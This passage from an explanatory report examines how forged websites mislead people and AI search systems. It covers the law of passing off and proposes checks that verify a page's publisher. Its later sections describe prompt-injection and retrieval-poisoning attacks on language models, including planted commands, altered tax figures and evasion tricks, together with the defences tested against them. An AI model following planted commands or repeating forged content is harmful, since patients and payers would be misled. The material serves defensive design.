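Both tools rely on an earlier visit to the real site, when the patient saved the password or registered the key. They also protect only logins, so neither would stop a patient from reading the forged advice about warfarin. A search system that retrieves a hospital's page for the first time has no saved record to compare it with, so it needs a trusted list of addresses from another source.

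### Leaving the page to check its publisher

The participant who judged 18 of the 19 sites correctly in the 2006 study used the unusual method of opening a second window, typing in each address himself and comparing the results. Sometimes he also searched for the organisation and compared the top result with the page he was judging. He had started doing this after a relative fell for a PayPal scam.

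Education researchers call a similar habit lateral reading, which means leaving a page to learn what others say about its publisher. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. In one task, they compared articles about bullying from two organizations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has an estimated 200 to 500 members.

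Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians couldn't choose between the two, and 60% of the students preferred the College. In another task, participants had to identify who was behind minimumwage.com, which describes itself as the project of a nonpartisan research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the institute.

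| Result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for assessing the College (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average score for assessing the Academy (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time before leaving the College's first page | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Found the firm behind minimumwage.com | 100% | 60% | 40% |

Two historians and nine students never left the College's first page. Historians are trained to question documents, but many relied on the College's name, logo and .org address, and seven of the ten commented on its list of references. One student guessed from the .org address that a government agency might have paid for the site. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the page, then searched for the organisation's name. When he came back more than a minute later, he recognised that the article's advice against singling out any group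 was aimed at programmes for gay pupils.

The American College of Pediatricians (2023) accused the researchers of bias and objected that the two groups who examined the text reached very different conclusions from the group that ignored it and looked for opinions online. The scoring did mark as wrong anyone who trusted the two bodies equally. But the College's size and origin are facts, and most of the historians and students did not find them. The minimum-wage task, which did not depend on anyone's view of the College, produced the same ranking of the three groups.

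The sample is a more serious limitation. Wineburg told Stanford News (2017) it was "the opposite of a random sample", and fact-checkers differ from students in many ways besides how they read. Later classroom trials tested whether other people could learn the method.

- **High schools.** In a randomised trial with about 500 students in one US school district, half received six 50-minute lessons in lateral reading. They then did twice as well as before on a test of spotting dubious websites, according to Andrews (2022), in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*. Even so, they earned only half of the possible points. The researchers who ran the trial had also written the lessons.
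- **A college civics course.** *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* compared 136 students who were taught the method with 94 who weren't. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (constantly), the taught students' rating of how often they found out who published a website rose from 3.01 to 3.53. The other students' rating rose from 2.76 to 2.97. The extra gain of 0.31 is about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the students' answers varied), which is a small effect, and it rests on what students said about themselves.
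- **Canadian schools.** Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, in *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, taught 2,278 pupils and found that the lessons increased both their preference for the method and their use of it. Only 316 of them were in classes with a matched control group.

These gains look better than those from phishing training, although the tests are too different to compare directly. This is possibly because the students were taught in class, where they couldn't close the page after ten seconds. They also used the method to get new evidence about a site, while most phishing advice is to look harder at evidence that the forger controls.

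### What carries over to language models

None of these studies included a language model, so any comparison with models is an inference that the researchers did not draw themselves.

Language models probably share the weakness of judging by appearance. A model given a page's text without its address is in the same position as the five people who never looked at the address bar. A program that checks addresses for the model works on the same principle as a password manager.

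Lateral reading also suits a search agent, which can look up a publisher before it relies on a page. The College and minimumwage.com published under their own names, so a search for those names turned up the truth about them. But a search for "Riverside Hospital" would return good reports of the real hospital, which could make a copy of its page look more trustworthy. To detect the copy, the agent would have to search for the hospital's true address and compare it with the address of the page it was reading. Lateral reading should work better against an invented "Riverside Institute for Safe Medicines", which no independent source would mention.

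Searching for information about a source can fail if the publisher controls the search results. One historian who tried to investigate minimumwage.com got a full page of results from the organisation she was checking. A forger can do the same to an agent by planting supporting pages, as Chen and colleagues showed with invented institutions.

The disappointing results of workplace training are a poor guide to what fine-tuning can achieve. Hospital staff skipped most of their lessons, whereas fine-tuning adjusts a model on every example its developer includes. A model also doesn't get bored or forget its training after a few months without practice, although later training can undo it. The effect is easier to measure too, because a developer can test a model on the same forged and genuine notices before and after training, millions of times if necessary. This prevents easier forgeries in the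 second test from being mistaken for progress.

Models are worse off than people in one respect. Copies of a model share the same parameters, so a forged page that fools one copy will probably fool most of the others that read it. By contrast, the vacation email fooled only about 31% of the hospital's staff, and Ho and colleagues note that employees who quickly report suspicious emails may protect the rest.

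This changes what an average failure rate means. Suppose 10% of forged pages fool a model every time and the rest never do. A forger can test drafts on the model in private and publish only one that works. If each draft independently has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 20 works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A page that works could then mislead nearly every patient whose chatbot retrieves it. A developer can also fix every copy of the model at once, but only after somebody notices the problem, and a patient who sees only the chatbot's answer is unlikely to report it.

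## What does the law of passing off count as a deceptive imitation?

A trader commits the wrong of passing off by misrepresenting goods or services as another's and so damaging the other's goodwill, the attraction that brings in customers. The claimant doesn't need a registered trade mark. English judges deciding whether an imitation is unlawful consider people as they are, including those who don't read labels, whereas phishing training tries to make people harder to fool. The Court of Appeal's *British Telecommunications Plc & Ors v One In A Million Ltd* (1998) traces the action to the reign of Elizabeth I, when a clothier sued a rival for putting his mark on badly made cloth.

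### The Jif Lemon case

The leading modern case, Reckitt & Colman v Borden, reached the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, in 1990. Teoh gives the facts in *Morons in a Hurry, Buying Lemons in a Jiffy*. Reckitt's Jif lemon juice had been sold in yellow plastic lemons since 1956. In 1985 a competitor, Borden, began selling its ReaLemon juice in plastic lemons. Borden stopped when Reckitt complained, then planned new versions with red or green caps and small labels that identified the juice as Borden's. The Law Society Gazette reported in February 1990 that Reckitt could not register the shape as a design because lemons are natural objects. Before the new lemons went on sale, Reckitt instead asked for an injunction, a court order forbidding an act.

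Lord Oliver's speech, which the case summary *Reckitt and Coleman Properties Ltd v Borden Inc* quotes, set out three things that a claimant must prove:

1. **Goodwill.** Buyers recognise the claimant's name, labelling or packaging as distinctive of its goods or services.
2. **Misrepresentation.** The defendant leads the public to believe that its goods or services are the claimant's, or is likely to.
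3. **Damage.** That mistaken belief harms the claimant, or is likely to.

Borden's labels were truthful, so Reckitt had to show that people would be deceived anyway. The trial judge found that shoppers paid little attention to the labels, because they could see that a plastic lemon held lemon juice. They assumed from the shape that any such lemon was a Jif, and the labels could not correct that mistake because they didn't read them. Nothing about Borden's versions would have drawn their attention, and a shopper who did notice a difference would probably have thought the lemon was a new kind of Jif. Some of the evidence came from surveys in rather artificial conditions, but the House of Lords accepted it.

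Lord Oliver and Lord Jauncey held that it was no defence that a more careful shopper would have read the label, because a court has to take customers as it finds them. Other judges have expected customers to take some minimum care. Lord Denning asked whether ordinary, sensible members of the public would be confused, and discounted confusion that affected only a "moron in a hurry".

Reckitt also did not have to prove that Borden meant to deceive anyone. The trial judge found that it did, and the Court of Appeal reversed that finding, but Borden still lost in both courts and in the House of Lords. The House of Lords had stated in Spalding v Gamage (1915) that a false representation is enough even if the person making it is completely innocent, although innocence may reduce the profits that person has to hand over. The tort protects the claimant's goodwill, which an honest mistake can damage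 as much as a fraud.

Intent still matters as evidence. In *United Biscuits v Asda*, a 1997 case about Asda's Puffin biscuits, the judge found passing off even though the branding was different. He took into account that Asda's side had changed the packaging only as much as it thought necessary to avoid being sued.

The injunction Reckitt won still allowed Borden to sell juice in plastic lemons if it took adequate steps to make clear to the final buyer that the juice was not Jif. Even so, Lord Bridge agreed only reluctantly, because a lemon is an obvious shape for a container of lemon juice.

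The Court of Appeal was still quoting Lord Oliver's speech in 2024, in a dispute between the supermarkets Lidl and Tesco. NIPC Law's *The Lidl v Tesco Appeal* (2024) includes his warning that earlier cases help only by analogy, because passing off generally depends on questions of fact. So in the Riverside example, a court would want evidence of how patients read the hospital's pages. A disclaimer at the foot of the forged page, such as "not affiliated with Riverside Hospital", would not protect the forger if patients still took the page for the hospital's.

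### Registering another organisation's name

The plastic lemons were a product, but the defendants in One in a Million, two dealers and their firms, had only registered well-known names as web addresses and had not yet used them. They held marksandspencer.com, sainsbury.com, bt.org and several others. They had also offered burgerking.co.uk to Burger King for £25,000 plus VAT, and told the company that the name would be available to any other interested party if it declined.

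The trial judge ruled that registering a deceptive name was not passing off in itself, because "there is no such tort as going equipped for passing-off". He still granted injunctions because he found that the dealers were threatening to commit passing off.

The Court of Appeal upheld the injunctions and also reasoned that the dealers had committed passing off as soon as they registered marksandspencer.co.uk. Anyone who looked up the domain in the public register of owners would have found One In A Million Ltd, and many would have concluded that the company was connected with Marks & Spencer. The registration therefore made a false representation, and it also eroded the retailer's exclusive claim to its name.

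The court's second argument is more useful against lookalike addresses, because few customers look up who owns a domain. The court held that a name can be an instrument of fraud, and that a court can stop someone from keeping such a name or passing it to others. Some names qualify because any realistic use would deceive people, as with Marks & Spencer, a name that means only that company. For other names, the court considers how similar they are to the claimant's, what the defendant intended, the type of trade and the surrounding circumstances.

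The dealers pointed out that some people are called Sainsbury and that other companies have "Virgin" in their names. The court accepted that those names could have honest uses but held that they were still instruments of fraud, because the dealers had chosen them for the goodwill attached to them.

The address riverside-hospitai.example would be easy to classify as deceptive. It is valuable only because it resembles the hospital's address, and the trial judge said that a court will normally assume deception in such cases, "for why else would the defendants choose it?" The name "riverside" alone is harder to classify because many towns have a Riverside clinic, school or restaurant, so a court would need evidence of what the owner meant to do with it.

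Later judges have applied the idea to phone4u.co.uk, which resembled the name of the retailer Phones 4u and, Out-Law reports, could not realistically be used without deceiving people. They have also extended it to a trade mark application, according to HCR Law's *Cybersquatter's appeal dismissed*. But a claimant who proves that a name is an instrument of fraud must still show goodwill in it. In a case described by IPKat (2019), the trial judge treated cybersquatting as proof of passing off in itself, and the Court of Appeal disagreed because the claimants had never alleged that they had goodwill in the name.

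### Charities, campaigners and public agencies

Most of the institutions that a medical forger would imitate don't trade for profit, but the law of passing off can still protect them. In 1979 the House of Lords described passing off as a misrepresentation by one trader that harms another, and judges have read "trader" broadly. In British Medical Association v Marsh (1931), the doctors' professional body stopped a chemist from using its initials.

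Charities can also sue one another for passing off. The British Diabetic Association, with 150,000 members, objected to a smaller charity that called itself the Diabetic Society. The Lawyer's *When charity ends up in court* describes this as the first such case between charities. The judge ordered the Society to stop using the name because it was too close to the Association's official one, and the public, including people who wished to donate or leave legacies, might confuse the two. He rejected the Association's claim that people also knew it by the nickname "Diabetic Society", because it hadn't proved enough of a reputation under that name. A hospital that everyone nearby calls "the Riverside" would likewise need evidence that patients use the name for it.

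In 2001 the Countryside Alliance, a non-profit campaign group with about 95,000 members, sued a man who was standing for a town council under its name. The Alliance never put up candidates, and the man, who until recently had public links with the far-right British National Party, was not a member, according to the Court of Appeal's *Burge & Anor v Haycock & Anor* (2001). The trial judge had ruled against the Alliance because of an earlier decision that a political party could not use passing off to protect its name, but the Alliance won its appeal. Law Society Gazette's *Court of Appeal decision over political party breaks ground on passing off* reports the court's view that a body with goodwill and significant activities deserves protection whether or not it is commercial. The candidate wasn't selling anything either, which suggests that someone who publishes free but false health advice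 under a hospital's name could also be liable.

Official status can strengthen a claim. In 2020 British Gymnastics, the sport's recognised governing body, won a case against the company UK Gymnastics. According to Fieldings Porter's *British Gymnastics scores 10 out of 10 trade mark dispute*, the judge found that people would take "UK Gymnastics" for the national governing body, of which there is only one. Deacon-Viney (2020), in *Public perception tips the balance*, says that the claimant's role as an authority helped its case.

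The closest case to impersonation of a public agency involves the UK's Intellectual Property Office (IPO), which registers patents and trade marks. A Seychelles company called Intellectual Property Agency Ltd sent owners an official-looking letter, headed "Reminder", that asked for a fee to renew their rights. It charged at least £1,280 to renew a trade mark, compared with the IPO's £200. Osborne Clarke (2015) reports that the company took in £1,334,234 and paid the IPO £227,724 in official fees, for a profit of £1,106,510.

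Although the company printed its real name on the letters, the judge found a misrepresentation because the overall presentation suggested an official source. Mondaq's *An end in sight to misleading renewal notices* quotes his remark that people "with lives not largely taken up with IP matters" might not remember the agency's exact name. There was also evidence that some recipients had been confused.

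The case was unusual in two ways. The IPO has no competitors, so it doesn't need goodwill to win customers, but the judge accepted that it had goodwill on evidence that included 307,000 website hits and about 8,600 helpline enquiries a month. The IPO had also lost no money, since it received its normal fee for each renewal. Simmons & Simmons' *Passing off may be more useful than you think* (2016) explains that harm to its standing among the people who use its services was enough. A hospital could make a similar argument if patients blamed it for advice that a forger had written.

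These decisions are weaker precedents than they look. The defendants didn't appear in the IPO case or the Countryside Alliance appeal, so no opposing lawyer argued that a monopoly agency can't have goodwill or that a parish election isn't trade.

### When an agency falls outside the tort

A foreign agency may have no passing-off claim in England. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim by a Hong Kong television company whose channels some people in Britain recognised, because it had no subscribers in the country. Solicitors Journal's *Brand reputation* explains that reputation without customers is not goodwill. The CDC could face the same objection if somebody in London copied its vaccine pages. It might reply that British doctors who consult those pages use its services, but it would have to persuade a court that reading a free website is enough to make them customers.

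A domestic agency's claim could also fail if the agency deals with hardly any members of the public. This might be a problem for a small expert committee that advises ministers, whereas the IPO could cite its callers as evidence. Nobody could sue over an invented body such as the "Riverside Institute for Safe Medicines", unless its name suggests a link with a real hospital.

### The American rules and the domain dispute procedure

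Other rules cover some of these gaps. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection regulator, has banned impersonating government bodies and businesses since April 2024, and the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act of 1999 covers domain names. The Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP) applies across borders because people who register domain names under endings such as .com agree to it by contract.

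| Route | Who brings the case | What they must show | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing off | The institution | Goodwill, misrepresentation and damage | Injunction, damages or the defendant's profits |
| FTC rule | The regulator | A false claim to be a government body or business, or to have its backing | Refunds and civil penalties |
| US cybersquatting statute | The trade mark owner | A confusingly similar domain and a bad-faith intent to profit | Transfer of the domain, and up to $100,000 for each |
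| UDRP | The trade mark owner | A confusingly similar domain, no legitimate interest in it, and bad faith | Transfer or cancellation of the domain |

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the imitated body has goodwill or has suffered harm, and the rule treats non-profit organisations as businesses, so it would cover the imitation of a hospital. But it applies only to conduct in or affecting commerce, so a page that gives false advice and sells nothing might fall outside it. The statute and the UDRP require bad faith, which passing off does not.

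Trade mark owners use the UDRP in large numbers. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which handles more of these disputes than any other body, received a record 6,282 domain cases in 2025, up from 6,168 in 2024 and 6,192 in 2023, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). Those figures include disputes under similar national policies. But GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* found that decisions across all five UDRP providers fell very slightly that year. The four providers other than WIPO issued about 44% of those decisions.

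WIPO (2025) lists phishing and fake invoices among the frauds that the procedure addresses. That procedure handles only a few thousand disputes a year, whereas Kintis and colleagues found 2.7 million domains that added a word to one of just 268 trade marks, though most of those domains may be harmless. The remedy also applies only to the domain name. It would not have helped against the fake Wells Fargo login page that Netcraft found on Google's hosting service, because Google owned the domain.

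### Who is deceived when a model reads the page?

These rules all developed in cases about people who look at a product, a letter or a web page themselves. A patient who asks a chatbot about warfarin may see only a sentence that begins "Riverside Hospital advises". None of the decisions above involved software that reads on a person's behalf, so any answer about chatbots has to come from older cases about middlemen.

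Those cases favour the hospital. In the 1850s a printer sold copies of a well-known eau de Cologne label to retailers, who knew they were copies. The court granted an injunction anyway, because the labels would let the retailers deceive their own customers. In an 1887 case, another judge said that a manufacturer who knowingly gives shopkeepers the means to deceive has put "an instrument of fraud into their hands". Both decisions depended on the effect on the final buyer. A lawyer for Riverside could argue that the model is a middleman like the shopkeeper, that the patient is the final buyer, and that whether software can be "deceived" is therefore irrelevant.

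In an 1880s case about sewing machines, a judge gave the example of corks marked "Moët and Chandon". The corks must be in the bottles and reach the retail buyer with them, so whoever makes deceptive corks is answerable for them. In AI search, the name "Riverside Hospital" in the text of a forged page is rather like the cork, because the model is likely to repeat it in its answer.

The One in a Million judgment offers some support for a defence the forger's lawyer could raise, that the patient never saw the forged page and the misleading sentence came from the chatbot. According to the judgment, a wine producer isn't liable if a waiter covers the bottle with a cloth and serves the wine as champagne, because the wine carried no false claim. This reasoning should protect someone who writes an honest page that a model wrongly attributes to Riverside, but not the forger, who put the hospital's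 name on the page.

The law is hardest to apply when people and models would read a page differently. A forger could hide the words "official website of Riverside Hospital" in text that a browser doesn't display but a retrieval system picks up. A person would see no imitation on the page, but a patient reading the model's answer would be misled. The hospital would win if courts considered that answer, but not if they considered only what human visitors see.

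A serious objection to judging by the chatbot's answer is that an honest publisher could be liable, because passing off doesn't require intent. A chatbot might keep confusing a second, genuine Riverside Hospital in another town with the first, although no sensible person reading the websites would. Making the second hospital liable for the chatbot's mistakes would abandon the protection that Lord Denning's test gives defendants. The instrument-of-fraud approach is a reasonable compromise, because it lets a court consider the publisher's purpose when the resemblance alone doesn't decide the case. A hidden claim to be the official site would be strong evidence of a dishonest purpose.

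The hospital might also sue the chatbot's operator, which told the patient that the forged advice came from Riverside. Innocence is no defence under Spalding v Gamage. But the operator wasn't offering its own service as the hospital's, so this claim would extend the tort further than a claim against the forger would.

The problem is clearest when an agent pays a bill without showing anyone the page, because no human is looking when the mistake is made. The hospital could argue that the patient meant to pay Riverside and that the forger took the money by using the hospital's name. The forger could argue that a misrepresentation needs a person to believe it. The hospital's argument seems better, because the patient believes afterwards that the hospital has been paid.

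### What a retrieval designer can borrow

Judges in passing-off cases have worked out a practical way to analyse imitation that a designer can use without settling any of these legal questions.

The analysis begins with the signs people use to identify where something comes from. For Riverside, these might include its full name, logo, web address and telephone number. Each needs evidence that people associate it with the hospital, as the diabetes charity discovered with its nickname. A designer who assumes that every page headed "Riverside" comes from one hospital will confuse it with other organisations called Riverside.

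The next question is how actual readers interpret those signs. In a retrieval system, the readers include the model as well as the patient. Shoppers relied on the shape of the lemon. A model that receives only text can't rely on a logo, but it may rely on a title or a string that resembles an address. The designer can find out which features matter by changing one at a time and checking whether the model still attributes the page to the hospital, much as Schuster and colleagues did with invented sources.

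The whole presentation matters because truthful details don't necessarily cancel a false impression. The renewal letters carried the sender's real name, yet their heading, logo and official look misled people. A filter that passes a page because the publisher's real name appears somewhere in the text would make the mistake the judge in the IPO case avoided.

Disclaimers need particular care in AI search. In the Jif case, there was evidence that shoppers could easily remove the labels after buying the lemons. Similarly, a model can read "not affiliated with Riverside Hospital" on a page and leave it out of the answer. Patients may also skip a warning that the system adds to its own answer. In both cases, the designer should check what patients believe after reading the answer, and treat the warning as inadequate if they still think the advice came from the hospital.

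The comparison fails in one respect, because a judge can order only the imitator to change and has to accept careless shoppers as they are. A model's designer has no power over the forger but can retrain the model or give it the result of an address check.

### Why the law can't replace checking

A court can act before anyone has been deceived. Reckitt won before Borden's new lemons reached the shops, and the domain dealers lost before they had used the names. But the institution has to discover the imitation and then pay for a case. By the time the IPO won, the imitator had submitted nearly 1,000 renewals.

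Winning may not bring the money back either. The court can't award more than £500,000, which left the company with about £600,000 of its profit, and Mondaq doubted that the IPO would collect the award from a company in the Seychelles. Complaints about such letters fell from 848 in 2013 to 262 in 2014, according to the Intellectual Property Office's *IP scammers face record financial liability* (2015), but the judgment came later and can't have caused the drop.

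Passing off also does not depend on the quality of the imitator's product. Nobody had to show that ReaLemon was worse than Jif, and most of the renewals the Seychelles company submitted went through. A forger who copied Riverside's warfarin page word for word could still be liable for presenting it as the hospital's. The false vaccine statement on the CDC's website would not be passing off, because the agency itself published it.

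## How should a retrieval system verify where a page comes from?

A court may take months to decide whether one page imitates another, but a retrieval system has to decide before it answers the patient. It needs separate answers to three questions:

- **Control.** Who controls the page's address?
- **Identity.** Is that party the institution named on the page?
- **Competence.** Is that institution a reliable authority on this claim?

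The forged warfarin page fails the identity check because the hospital doesn't own riverside-hospitai.example. The vaccine statement on the CDC's own site in November 2025 passed the control and identity checks but was false. Competence varies with the claim. Riverside is the best authority on its own clinic hours, one of many good sources on warfarin, and no authority on income tax.

### Evidence of control

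To find out who controls an address, software has to isolate the registrable domain, and no simple rule does this. Keeping the last two parts of the address works for a .com site, but it would treat every site under .co.uk as having the same owner, "co.uk". Each registry decides at which level names can be registered, so the only method is to keep a list, as the Public Suffix List project explains. Mozilla volunteers maintain this list, which software can download.

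The list also helps with services that many people share. *The Public Suffix List* (2020), a guide from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, gives the example of Tumblr, a blogging service. Some firewalls use the list to distinguish github.io, where anyone can publish, from github.com, which GitHub runs. A system with an old copy of the list could credit a stranger's page to the company that hosts it.

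An ordinary website certificate is little evidence of where a page comes from, since a forger can get one too. But the major browsers expect issuers to record each certificate in public logs that nobody can edit without detection. Riverside could watch these logs for names like its own and might learn of riverside-hospitai.example on the day the forger got a certificate, before any search engine had indexed the page. The logs' operators will probably stay important, because Google (2026) plans to invite them in early 2027 to help launch a new type of certificate for Chrome.

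A domain's age is weaker evidence. Realcdc.org was about two months old when its copy of the CDC's vaccine pages drew attention in March 2025. But a new clinic's domain is just as young, and a scammer who buys an expiring domain at auction may keep its original creation date. A retrieval system should therefore check further when the date is recent and give an old date almost no weight.

### Evidence of identity

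Some domain endings are open only to certain organisations. CISA's *Eligibility for .gov domains* limits .gov names to US government bodies, from federal agencies to school districts. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, verifies each applicant's identity, checks whether the applicant can act for the organisation, and requires approval from a senior official. It says the review usually takes about ten business days. In 2014, the government technology office 18F announced the release of the full list of .gov domains, which had 5,300 entries (18F, 2014). Hurricane Electric's *gov TLD Report* (2026) listed 16,307 in July 2026.

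The ending of a web address, such as .gov, doesn't identify the institution on its own. If a system accepted any .gov address as the CDC's, an intruder could post false vaccine advice on a small town's website and have it pass as the agency's. The system has to look for cdc.gov specifically.

The British health service has a similar ending, nhs.uk. NHS England's *Sub-domain of the apex domains* allows NHS trusts and GP surgeries to use it, but not charities or most companies. Even the charitable arm of an NHS trust has to use another ending. NHS England's *Apply for a new NHS.UK domain* requires applicants to have a code from the Organisation Data Service. The code ties each address to an organisation that the health service already has on record.

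Many genuine public bodies have addresses outside these endings. The UK government's guidance, *Get a non-government domain name*, gives legalservicesboard.org.uk as an example of an exempt address. US federal executive agencies must report all their other domains to a public list, *Government Domains Outside .Gov and .Mil*. Anyone can submit a domain to that list, so its value depends on how carefully the maintainers review submissions.

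A private hospital needs another way to prove its identity. In *Who killed the EV cert?*, Lindsay (2026) suggests that AI agents could make Extended Validation certificates useful again, even though people rarely noticed them. Lindsay's company sells identity certificates, but the idea is plausible because software can read the certificate on every visit. To avoid confusing two organisations with the same name, the system would have to compare the registration number in the certificate with the hospital's entry in an official register.

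The European Union has its own version, the qualified website authentication certificate (QWAC). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) sets technical standards for these certificates from 6 January 2027. An issuer can provide a QWAC as a standalone certificate or bind it to an ordinary one. Firefox has verified and displayed QWACs since version 153, released on 21 July 2026, according to Mozilla's *Firefox 153 release notes for developers (Stable)* (2026) and its general release notes. The change applies to desktop but not Android.

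Dikshit et al. (2025), in *EU Policies Meet Global Practices*, describe a dispute over the EU's requirement that browsers recognise and display these certificates. In open letters, security researchers and browser makers warned of harm to trust and interoperability, while others dismissed those warnings as disinformation. A retrieval system could read the certificates without settling that dispute, but only if it saves them along with the text when it fetches a page.

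A certificate identifies a website, whereas signed content identifies whoever signed a particular file. The best-known standard, C2PA, comes from a coalition of technology and media companies and attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits. It is mostly used for images, video and audio. The signer's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and signs it with a secret key. If Riverside signed its warfarin leaflet, a forger could not change the ibuprofen warning without invalidating the signature.

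But the forger could remove the record or sign the altered leaflet under another name. Few organisations sign everything they publish, so a missing signature is weak evidence of forgery unless the hospital has announced that it signs all its leaflets.

### A procedure in six steps

Ordinary software can do most of the checking. The following sequence is a design, not a tested product.

1. **Extract the claimed institution.** A model reads the question and the page, then names the body that the page presents as its publisher. A newspaper that quotes Riverside isn't impersonating it, so the model has to distinguish publishers from bodies that a page merely mentions. If several hospitals share the name, the system asks the patient which town.
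2. **Look up the official address independently.** Software searches a register for the institution. It ignores the page's own links and any address the model remembers, since Netcraft found that remembered addresses were often wrong.
3. **Compare exactly.** The software follows any redirects, extracts the registrable domain of the final address and compares it with the register. The result is a match, a mismatch or no record.
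4. **Attach the result outside the page's text.** The page's author must not be able to write or change it.
5. **Look for the same advice on the official site.** The system starts from the address in the register, not from a link in the search results.
6. **Answer, warn or abstain.** The choice depends on both the address check and what the official site contains.

Suppose the patient asks what Riverside Hospital advises about warfarin and ibuprofen, and the top result is riverside-hospitai.example/warfarin. The register lists riverside-hospital.example, so the software records a mismatch and doesn't use the page as evidence of the hospital's advice. It opens the official site, searches for "warfarin" and finds the warning about bleeding. The chatbot passes on that warning and links to the genuine page.

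The table shows what the system could do in other situations.

| Address check | Official site | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Confirms the advice | Answer and name the hospital |
| Match | Confirms advice that conflicts with strong medical evidence | Report the hospital's advice and the conflict |
| Mismatch | Gives different advice | Give the official advice, and warn the patient if they mention the other page |
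| Mismatch | Has nothing on the subject | Explain that it couldn't confirm the hospital's advice, and offer general medical information from a named source |
| No record | Unknown | Describe the page as unconfirmed, and suggest calling a number from an independent directory |

Step 5 matters because many mismatches are false alarms. If the failed page was the hospital's own booking site, the official site would probably link to it, and the patient would still get an answer. Step 2 works like a password manager and step 5 like lateral reading, but the software performs both every time.

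Payments need a stricter rule. An agent shouldn't send a deposit when there is a mismatch or no record, unless the official site links to the payment page.

### Keeping the result out of the page's reach

A forged page can include a false statement that it was verified, so the software has to deliver the real result through a channel that the page's author can't write to.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a way to verify where a page comes from without retraining the model. Code ranks each input by how it arrived, regardless of any claims it contains about itself. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, then stored documents, then web pages. Text that combines several inputs takes the lowest rank among them, so a web page can't gain authority by being combined with a more trusted input.

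The model first rewrites each lower-ranked input as plain facts, dropping any commands. The program then places the results in separate blocks, each labelled with its rank and marked with a random string that changes with every request, so a forger who wrote a fake block in advance wouldn't know the string. The model answers from these blocks, while the program decides which task to perform and whether to allow any action.

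Shkolnikov tested the system with one model, Gemma 4 26B. The table compares it with putting everything into a single prompt.

| Test | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Resisted planted commands | 27% | 94% |
| Followed the higher-ranked source in a conflict | 52% | 100% |
| Resisted a planted false fact | 67% | 82% |
| Credited a fact found only on the web to its source | 0% | 92% |

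The tests were small, with 40 conflicts and 25 tests of crediting a source, and the difference for false facts could be due to chance. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 77% to 73%. The system still resisted 87% of planted commands when another model designed attacks to defeat it.

These figures are measurements, and the system might do worse against a cleverer attacker. Shkolnikov proved a narrower claim, that a lower-ranked input cannot change the task or trigger an action, by checking 8,729 combinations of ranked inputs and showing that the result extends to longer ones. This guarantee holds however badly the model behaves, provided that nobody has tampered with the code or the ranks it assigns.

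The proof doesn't cover the content of the answer, so it can't stop the model from repeating false advice about warfarin. It also doesn't stop a forged page from redirecting a payment. If a patient tells an agent to pay Riverside's deposit, that request authorises the payment, but the design lets retrieved text supply the details, including the account number.

The tested version gives all web pages the same rank, so it would treat Riverside's page and the copy alike. An operator could add a higher rank for pages that pass the address check. In Shkolnikov's design, a rank can rise only through a token that the page's content can't forge, and the address checker could issue that token. The proof would still hold for the new ranking, but somebody would have to retune the prompts and measure the model's resistance again.

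Labels in separate blocks help only if the model uses them properly. Software can avoid that risk by removing a page whose claimed publisher doesn't match its address before the model reads it. The chatbot can also display the confirmed publisher and address beside its answer, taking them from the address checker's record instead of the model's text.

### Comparing a page with other documents

Address checks can't detect false advice on a genuine site. For that, a system has to compare the claim with other evidence.

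*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) tested this on altered figures in US tax documents. Many defences compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. These barely change when an amount in the text changes. Raising a tax deduction by $50,000 gave an embedding with a similarity of 0.9998 to the original, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction.

RAGShield extracts each figure from a document, along with its unit and what it refers to, and compares it with what other documents in the collection give for the same item. If three documents give a standard deduction of $15,000 and a new one gives $15,500, the system blocks the new one. It also has a calendar of when agencies normally update their figures and flags changes at other times.

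The documents were five publications of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, split into 2,742 passages. Patil altered 86 figures in five ways each, some by as little as a dollar. RAGShield caught all 430 alterations, while a defence based on embeddings missed 82% of them.

That perfect score applies only to figures the system could cross-check. Patil chose the 86 because each appeared in at least two passages, and left out 113 others that didn't. In a separate test, 43 of 139 attacks designed to evade the system (31%) succeeded. They hid the number from the extractor by spelling it out, writing it as "$15.5K" or giving it as a percentage of another amount. The method also needs most of its sources to be honest.

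Patil's test for false alarms was weak because its 100 general passages contained no government figures for RAGShield to check. A better test would use genuine documents in which an agency had changed a figure. The calendar helps a system check annual tax updates, but a hospital can change a clinic's telephone number at any time.

Patil also shows why signatures aren't enough. An employee with a valid signing key can change a figure and sign the altered document, and a system that checks only signatures will accept it.

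Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, use agreement between documents more broadly. Their method assumes that credible documents resemble one another, so it scores each by its estimated distance from an unseen "true" document. With three documents, it can calculate document i's distance from the three distances between pairs:

distance of i from the truth = ½ × (d(i, j) + d(i, k) − d(j, k))

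Here d is the squared distance between two embeddings, and the credibility score is 1 divided by the result. The method then puts the scores in the prompt or uses them to adjust how much attention the model gives each document.

Putting the scores in the prompt often helped. It raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on the HotpotQA questions from 43% to 50%, but lowered Gemma 7B's from 26.6% to 22.6%.

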